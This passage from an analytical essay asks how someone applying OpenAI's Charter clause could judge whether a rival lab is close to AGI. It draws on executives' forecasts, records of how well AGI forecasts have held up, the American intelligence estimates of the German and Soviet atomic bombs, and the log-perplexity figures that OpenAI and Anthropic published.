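Leaders can also narrow a forecast after making it. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but his original remark had seemed to be about programming in general. When a leader makes a forecast, a judge should therefore write down what would count as it coming true.

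### Statements that cost nothing

A chief executive who needs investors, staff and chips has a reason to say that AGI is near whether or not it is. If she would say so 95% of the time when it is near and 90% of the time when it isn't, her statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, which would raise a judge's estimate that AGI is near from 25% to 26%.

Her silence would be more informative. On the same figures, she would fail to make the claim 5% of the time if AGI were near and 10% of the time if it weren't. Silence would therefore halve the odds that AGI is near, lowering the estimate from 25% to 14%. By the same reasoning, Altman's request in January 2025 that fans lower their expectations was better evidence than his claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But the request may also have served his interests, because customers who expect less are less likely to be disappointed.

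Futurism noted how well the January claim suited OpenAI's business pitch that it could build valuable AI with enough money and computing power. Altman's August forecast also came at a convenient time. *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, argues that he needs to produce AGI before OpenAI goes public next year. The forecast could still be correct, but its convenience gives a judge another explanation for why he made it.

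OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft, and under their earlier contract the payments would have ended once OpenAI reached AGI. Nadella therefore had a financial reason to be sceptical in February. In April the companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology could do, so Brockman could welcome the AGI era without affecting them. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

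Company leaders risk little by making vague claims, partly because nobody can prove such claims wrong. In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that AGI had arrived "for many tasks", which would be hard to dispute. Nvidia took a much bigger risk with a precise claim, announcing a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. According to 凤凰网, the test's creator, François Chollet, replied within hours that Nvidia had used only the public demonstration games, so the score didn't count as a result on the full benchmark.

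### What leaders know that others don't

The best reason to listen to company leaders is that they have seen models nobody outside has used. In August Altman told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters". On 2 September he promised much more capable models soon and said, "Take our word for it" (Allen, 2026, *Axios interview*). OpenAI released Astra the next day and reported that it had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, so Altman's August prediction was at least partly right.

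Altman had probably seen some of those results before he made the prediction, which makes it more useful to an outsider. When a leader describes a model the company has already trained, a judge can learn about it weeks before its release. Inside knowledge helps less in predicting what the company will be able to do in two years, because nobody has seen the models it will have then.

Leaders can also be sincere but wrong. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies, join them and stay when the work is difficult. Agreement among leaders is therefore weaker evidence that AGI is near than it would be if the companies had chosen them at random.

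Asking several employees a precise question may reveal more than interviewing the chief executive. Tech Trenches describes a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 was likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. After Anthropic followed up to clarify the answers, none of the 16 thought so. The question specified a job, a deadline and a threshold of probability, and most of Altman's remarks include none of these. But Anthropic had a stake in the answer, because a "yes" might have obliged it to add safeguards.

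### Testimony, filings and costly actions

Testimony under oath ought to be more reliable than statements on a podcast, because a witness who lies can go to prison. It works best for facts about the past. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter testified about the Safety and Security Committee, a group of nonprofit directors that oversees the company's safety decisions and that he chairs. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. His colleagues could contradict him if that were false. Similar testimony from a rival's directors would help whoever applies the clause decide whether the rival was "safety-conscious".

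Opinions about AGI are much harder to test in court. In what appears to be testimony from the same case, Brockman said we are 80 percent of the way to AGI, according to techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*. A lawyer couldn't prove that the right figure was 60. The figure also isn't a probability or a date, and the last fifth of the work might take longer than everything before it.

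A company's incentives in a prospectus are nearly the opposite of those in an interview. Lawyers want to warn investors about everything that could go wrong, so a warning that AGI may never arrive carries little risk for the company. A confident claim is riskier because it could lead to lawsuits, so Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI deserves more weight for appearing in its prospectus. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, so outsiders can't yet compare it with Altman's interviews.

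Spending is harder to fake, but it can have several explanations. In October 2025, Altman announced plans to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power, which suggests that he expected AI to keep improving. Two months later, he said that OpenAI would have twice the revenue if it had twice the computing power, according to The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*. If so, the spending could make commercial sense without AGI. OpenAI's decision to abandon video generation, which Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* describes, may be better evidence of its beliefs. The company chose to concentrate on text models, which Brockman expected to lead to AGI, though it may also have wanted to save money.

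In August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. In the following week, the number of chips running training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the decline. By giving up work to pause training, a company seems to show that it takes its own model seriously, but a judge who heard only about the restrictions would greatly overestimate how much work OpenAI gave up.

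Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman have also asked AI companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can become, with safeguards before each step up. They would have less reason to ask if they thought such AI was decades away. But OpenAI gives up little by asking unless it accepts a limit before its competitors do.

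### OpenAI's dated research goals

In October 2025 Altman publicly set goals for OpenAI to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). He warned that OpenAI might fail completely at them. Because the goals had dates, he risked some embarrassment by announcing them.

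On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The best-known figure in the announcement is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for eight hours uses four agent-workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's agents might spend hours on something a person would finish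 in twenty minutes.

Success rates measure progress toward the goal more directly. OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, across tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning. One of the more persuasive details, though incidental, is that several teams noticed falling attendance at their office hours for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

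OpenAI probably met its goal of building an "automated research intern" as it defined it, though Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) fairly objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the result. The definition allows for human direction, so the interventions don't disqualify the system. The TasteVal results also make the claim believable, since they show a rival's model choosing experiments more efficiently than human experts. The evidence is thinnest for tasks lasting several days, because OpenAI's clearest figure on interventions covers tasks of less than one working day.

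OpenAI did worse on another goal. It had hoped that ChatGPT would reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but The Information reported in late July 2026 that ChatGPT was still just short. The miss was obvious because the target was a specific number, whereas OpenAI had much more freedom to decide what counted as an intern.

The second goal matters more for the clause because March 2028 falls within two years of today. An automated researcher wouldn't be AGI under the Charter's definition, but it could speed up the remaining work toward AGI, with about nine months of those two years left. If Anthropic or Google is level with OpenAI, it might have a similar system around the same time. Anyone judging how close a rival is would need to know the rival's own schedule to say more.

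OpenAI now says it wants a system that can advance AI research "under human supervision". That description could fit a system that checks in once a month or one that needs correcting every afternoon. If OpenAI published a test for the 2028 goal now, outsiders could recognise a failure as easily as they recognised the shortfall in ChatGPT users.

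## How well people have judged such things before

Researchers, forecasters and prediction markets, as well as company leaders, predict when AGI will arrive, and enough of their shorter-range forecasts can now be checked to show how they tend to go wrong. In the 1940s, American officials faced a similar problem when they tried to judge how close a secret rival, first Germany and then the Soviet Union, was to an atomic bomb. They thought Germany was much closer than it was, and the Soviet Union much further away.

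### Surveys of researchers

For more than a decade, AI researchers have answered surveys about when AGI might arrive. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

Later answers changed a lot within a year. One survey gave 2060 as the median date for machines that beat people at every task. A survey a year later, the most recent large one that Sarma and colleagues found when they wrote in early 2026, gave 2047. Between the same two surveys, the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. It seems more likely that the researchers' earlier answers had little basis than that they learned an enormous amount in a year.

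80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters. All five had moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable.

### The range of forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Its survey in April and May 2026 defined AGI as an AI system on sale to the public that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The standard is performance in 2025, so the threshold can't shift as jobs change, as it could under the Charter's definition.

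According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Without the "if", 2050 sounds firmer than it is. The overall chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%, and the chance by 2050 is about 40%. (Combining medians like this is only approximate.)

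The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, expects AGI far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term roughly for AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers, even if it could have the best human team in the world. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

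The investor Nathan Benaich published his yearly *State of AI Report* on 8 October, and its last prediction is "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction comes with no definition, which will make it hard to grade next year. Benaich normally grades his predictions, and he rated the previous year's ten as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

| Source of the forecast | What has to happen | Date or chance |
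|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, in Sarma and colleagues, early 2026 | AGI, under various definitions | 2030s |
| Superforecasters, April to May 2026 | AGI under the panel's definition | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
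| Experts, April to May 2026 | AGI under the panel's definition | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

If a judge applied the trigger today, the two years would end in December 2028. The panel's experts put the chance of AGI by then far below 20%, while Lifland and colleagues put it at roughly even by December 2027. Depending on which forecasters they trusted, a judge could find AGI within the two years very unlikely or about as likely as not. The Charter's definition of AGI also includes physical work, which neither group's definition requires. The judge would still have to consider which company would build AGI.

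Part of the gap may come from when the forecasts were made. The panel answered before a summer and autumn of rapid progress, and Lifland and colleagues changed their minds a lot in under three months. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Their forecasts come partly from a model that simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how quickly AI speeds up its own development. In August, even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. They now infer from METR's report that the factor is about 1.7. Among the simulated futures that matched this figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler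 methods, such as extending recent trends, gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

This agreement is less reassuring because several of the methods start from figures about a single company. Tadepalli's argument that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration would, if correct, weaken all of those methods at once. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for half of that, AI's own contribution is a speedup of about 1.4 (the square root of 2). Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions, so a judge can't assume that they have fixed it.

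### Forecasts that have come due

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

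People who followed AI closely did only slightly better. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, yet he gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of these problems by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

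A tournament in 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks of language and mathematics, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

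These four surprises had much the same cause, as language models improved faster than people expected. They are therefore closer to one large miss than to four separate ones as evidence for a judge. The same forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

Shorter-term forecasts by AI enthusiasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, who forecast around the start of 2025 how far AI would progress by the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares some of their median forecasts with the outcomes. It also includes two forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI has already met or nearly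 met.

| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 421 respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on cybersecurity contests (Cybench), end of 2025 | 421 respondents | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
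| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 421 respondents | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Panel experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

METR published the 3.1-hour result three days before the panel's survey closed, so a forecast for the end of the year was nearly out of date before the survey ended. Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, also went out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030, but AI reached 33% soon after that survey closed.

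Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He blames part of his own error on not knowing whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

A judge might do better by extending a trend than by asking a person. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which gave the rules some advantage. Extending a trend also requires data on the right quantity,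 and nobody has a trend line for the share of economically valuable work at which AI outperforms people.

### Whether past errors should move the date

Most of these forecasts were too slow, and the errors were largest for tasks that a computer or an expert can mark. Forecasts about the wider economy held up better, which weakens the case for bringing every AGI forecast forward. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The Charter's definition concerns paid work, which benchmarks measure badly. But AI companies' revenue, which does measure something customers pay for, grew much faster than even the enthusiasts expected.

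Forecasters haven't always erred in the same direction. Javier Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) studies Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. It cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. A correction based on forecasting errors from the last two years would have been wrong then, and could be wrong again.

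A study of about a million settled questions on four prediction platforms found that forecasts on most subjects generally matched how often the predicted events happened, but it also found systematic bias in some of the areas with the most at stake (reported in EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026). A good overall record doesn't show that a platform's AGI forecast is sound, because AGI is a single event with no close precedent.

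Checking who did best on short-term questions hasn't so far shown which forecasters a judge should trust about AGI. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks. Two people can both expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still disagree by decades about AGI, because only one of them thinks the scores measure progress towards it.

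### Forecasts about anyone and forecasts about one rival

Nearly all these forecasts are about when somebody will build AGI, so even a perfect one wouldn't show whether a particular rival is close. The panel's question also requires a system that is on sale and a majority of panelists who agree about it, and a rival might have AGI internally for months before either was true. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is more useful to a judge because it draws heavily on evidence about Anthropic. But OpenAI would need similar evidence about every serious rival, and METR's report covers only one.

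There is also little record of how well people predict which company will be ahead. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The forecast was for whichever company was largest, so even a perfect figure wouldn't have identified Anthropic. The history of nuclear weapons provides a better record of judgments about one particular rival that was hiding its work.

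### The German bomb

American scientists had good reasons to fear a German bomb. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The German government began a uranium research programme in April 1939 and banned uranium exports. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, writes that leading scientists warned President Roosevelt of a German head start of as much as two years. Germany had also quickly repaired a damaged plant in Norway that made heavy water, a crucial ingredient for one kind of reactor, according to HistoryNet. None of these facts about how Germany had started showed how far it had got.

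At first the Americans had only scraps of information about that. Preston (2017) argues that this uncertainty and fear of the worst case led the Allies to assume that Germany was trying to build a bomb and to go to great lengths to build one first. In 1943 the US government put General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, in charge of all atomic intelligence. That year it also created the Alsos mission, a group of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German laboratories, papers and physicists.

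In Paris in August 1944, the mission questioned the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. According to the Nuclear Museum, he believed the Germans had "made little progress", but many people did not entirely trust him. The decisive evidence came in November from Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading scientists at the university. The captured scientists wouldn't talk, but they had left their papers behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later called these "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapon and was far behind in reactor research.

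The Strasbourg papers were more convincing than Joliot-Curie's opinion partly because the Germans hadn't written them for the Americans to read. Goudsmit also credited the mission's speed, since it arrived before anyone could remove or alter the evidence. By then the first American test was eight months away, so the United States had spent most of the race competing with a program that was making little progress.

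### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than the CIA's analysts had predicted. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) says their projections became "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 they expected a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, in an estimate reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated these dates five days before the test.

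The analysts first hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the Second World War began. By March 1948 the CIA's staff abroad were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. So the analysts turned to things they thought they could measure, above all uranium. Geological surveys from before the war suggested that the Soviet Union had very little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere.

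They combined this with their own country's experience. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, 31 months before their first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts presented as the worst case and called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that date.

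The CIA did have evidence that the uranium figures were wrong. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nothing outside nuclear work required so much of it. Calculations suggested that the Soviets might be making 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

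At that rate, the uranium that the analysts thought the Soviets had would have run out in less than four years. The analysts decided that the reserves couldn't support such a large project and that the project must be going badly, when they could have concluded that the Soviets had more uranium. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains that the West didn't know about.

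According to a State Department (1949) note that accompanied the estimate of 1 July 1949, the Americans had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. They also had signs that the Soviets had finished a chemical plant with the "earmarks" of one for extracting plutonium, a fuel for bombs. The note warned that they might have misread this evidence. It also explained that the estimate assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners wanted to be on the safe side. The estimate still gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, although the Soviets were then only eight weeks from testing one.

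The analysts learned they were wrong from the explosion itself. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive particles on its filters. Burr (2009), drawing on declassified documents, reports that this was the detection system's 112th alert and that natural events had caused the other 111. Several laboratories then confirmed that the particles came from a bomb. The Air Force's technical office wrote up its findings on 19 September. The next day the CIA's analysts, who had little contact with that work, circulated a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

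The detection system had been running routinely only since that spring, so the United States might well have missed a test a year earlier.

A CIA memorandum in October compared the test with the July estimate's "earliest possible" date of mid-1950. That month the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", arguing that the error was only a few months. The error was nearly four years when measured from the estimate's most probable date. A judge who gives both an earliest date and a likely one can later defend whichever turns out closer. Anyone assessing OpenAI's rivals should therefore say in advance which date they will act on.

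### Why the errors went in opposite directions

The Americans admired German science and thought little of Soviet science. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, argues that these reputations shaped both the estimates and how hard the Americans worked to check them. Fear of German physicists led the government to give Groves a single, well-funded intelligence organisation. After the war the government broke it up because officials believed they had years to spare. The remaining analysts, now scattered, produced estimates that seemed to confirm that belief.

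Steury puts more weight on the uranium figures and on a general failure to piece the evidence together. The analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, and he suggests that they may have trusted geological data over an informant's reports because the data looked more scientific. Their office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them wholly about the Soviet bomb. These explanations fit together fairly well, because someone who already thinks a rival is backward will more readily believe a low estimate of its uranium supply.

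The Americans also estimated the Soviet timetable from their own project, although the Soviets had advantages the Americans had lacked: they knew a bomb would work, could read an official American account of the project, and had spies inside it. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, but the CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that it had not helped at all.

AI companies could easily repeat some of these mistakes. OpenAI might underrate a rival because its staff don't respect the rival's researchers, or assume that the rival must repeat every step OpenAI took. Outsiders' estimates of a rival's computing power are a little like the uranium surveys. They are the most careful figures available, so a judge may keep relying on them even when rougher evidence suggests that the rival has found a way to use fewer chips.

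### Where the comparison breaks down

These are two cases from one decade, and historians know how both turned out. In hindsight, the calcium clearly mattered, but at the time it was one report among many, and some of the others were reassuring. The July 1948 estimate, for example, noted that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed" by the project's lack of progress the summer before.

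After the laboratories had examined the particles from the plane, leading American scientists agreed that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. No such evidence would settle whether a rival had built AGI, because people disagree about what AGI is. No laboratory could check, for instance, Greg Brockman's declaration in September that OpenAI had reached it.

Nuclear bombs need uranium, reactors and large chemical plants, all of which leave traces. AI needs chips and electricity, which outsiders can partly track, but its methods and trained models are information. Soviet spies could steal a bomb design, but the Soviets still needed uranium and factories to build it. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the method and perhaps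 the model itself. A project that looked years behind could then catch up in days, and an outsider tracking its chips would notice no change.

In other ways OpenAI is better placed than the CIA was. It can test its rivals' released models, hire people who have worked for them and read what they tell investors. The CIA's analysts had nothing comparable to examine until the Soviets tested a bomb. But OpenAI can't send soldiers to seize a competitor's papers, as the Alsos mission did in Strasbourg. It would need the rival's permission to see them, or would have to rely on the account of someone the rival had already given access.

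## What information from inside the rival would add

AI companies rarely publish measurements of models they haven't released, but OpenAI did in late 2026, and Anthropic replied with its own twelve days later. Both have also begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. They did this for safety reasons, but the results give some idea of what a judge could learn from a rival that chose to cooperate.

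### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) reported the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, including an unreleased one. The figures are for each model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

To calculate log-perplexity, a tester shows the model an unseen text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, drops the minus sign, and averages the results. Suppose the next three tokens had probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The log-perplexity is

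(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77.

A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 0.77 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 46%.

*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the values that Pachocki links to particular abilities. The middle column of the table converts them into probabilities, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities at that level |
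|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| About 0.91 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving one long-open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Expected new abilities that nobody can yet name or test |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and a model that solves problems mathematicians had left open for years, so anyone using this measure has to pay attention to differences of a single percentage point.

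*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70, and with it the next set of abilities, in under five months at the new rate, well inside the clause's two-year window. At the old rate it would take almost three years, by which time the window would have closed.

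The change of pace may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so that within a few months it could apply the research it had accumulated and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI making up for delayed progress, and a judge who extended it for two years would expect too much. But another burst could follow. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks that breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

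Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants developers to use such figures to set common limits. Rivals' figures would be more useful for applying the clause, because OpenAI already knew its own position and needs to know where its rivals are.

### Objections to the measure

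The most serious objection is that log-perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding good results on tasks it attempts. This can transform what the model can do without changing its log-perplexity. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) uses Anthropic's own index of general capability to reproduce some of the examples Anthropic gave in its reply.

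| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 and o3, but both were more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A judge who tracked OpenAI by this measure alone would have thought it was making almost no progress during some of its most productive years.

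According to 杨's summary, Pachocki's answer is that later training draws out abilities the model already has from pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much each stage contributes. It studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so someone watching only log-perplexity would miss about half of the progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%). GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by two points on the same index. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

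Log-perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, while another treats it as a single token and gives it 25%. Both models give the whole word a 25% chance, but the log-perplexity is 0.69 for the first and 1.39 for the second. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tester can easily correct for this by dividing the total log loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

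The choice of test text is harder to correct for. OpenAI used a small amount of text from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so they would improve faster on this test than on other writing. He suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Ivanov's results are reassuring, because he measured log-perplexity on code, web pages and miscellaneous text and got similar results from each. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also notes that the text is code, but still takes the figures as good evidence that pretraining continues to improve.

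The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has a different complaint. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would appear at which value. OpenAI matched the abilities in its list to values after seeing what each model could do. Nobody seems to have a good reply to this, and Pachocki concedes much of it when he says that no tests exist yet for the abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70.

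He also admits that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. Some text is unpredictable for any reader, so the floor must be above zero. If the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.60, a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same drop would remove about a sixth. The drop could therefore be a huge advance or a fairly modest one.

### The same figures from a rival

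On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded "in kind" by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Someone at OpenAI judging whether Anthropic is close to AGI now has nearly the same information about Anthropic as the public has about OpenAI.

The most useful inside information concerns models that outsiders can't test. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower log-perplexity than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's capability index. A judge who knew only about the released models would have thought Anthropic was further from AGI than it was, and the charts let a reader roughly estimate by how much.

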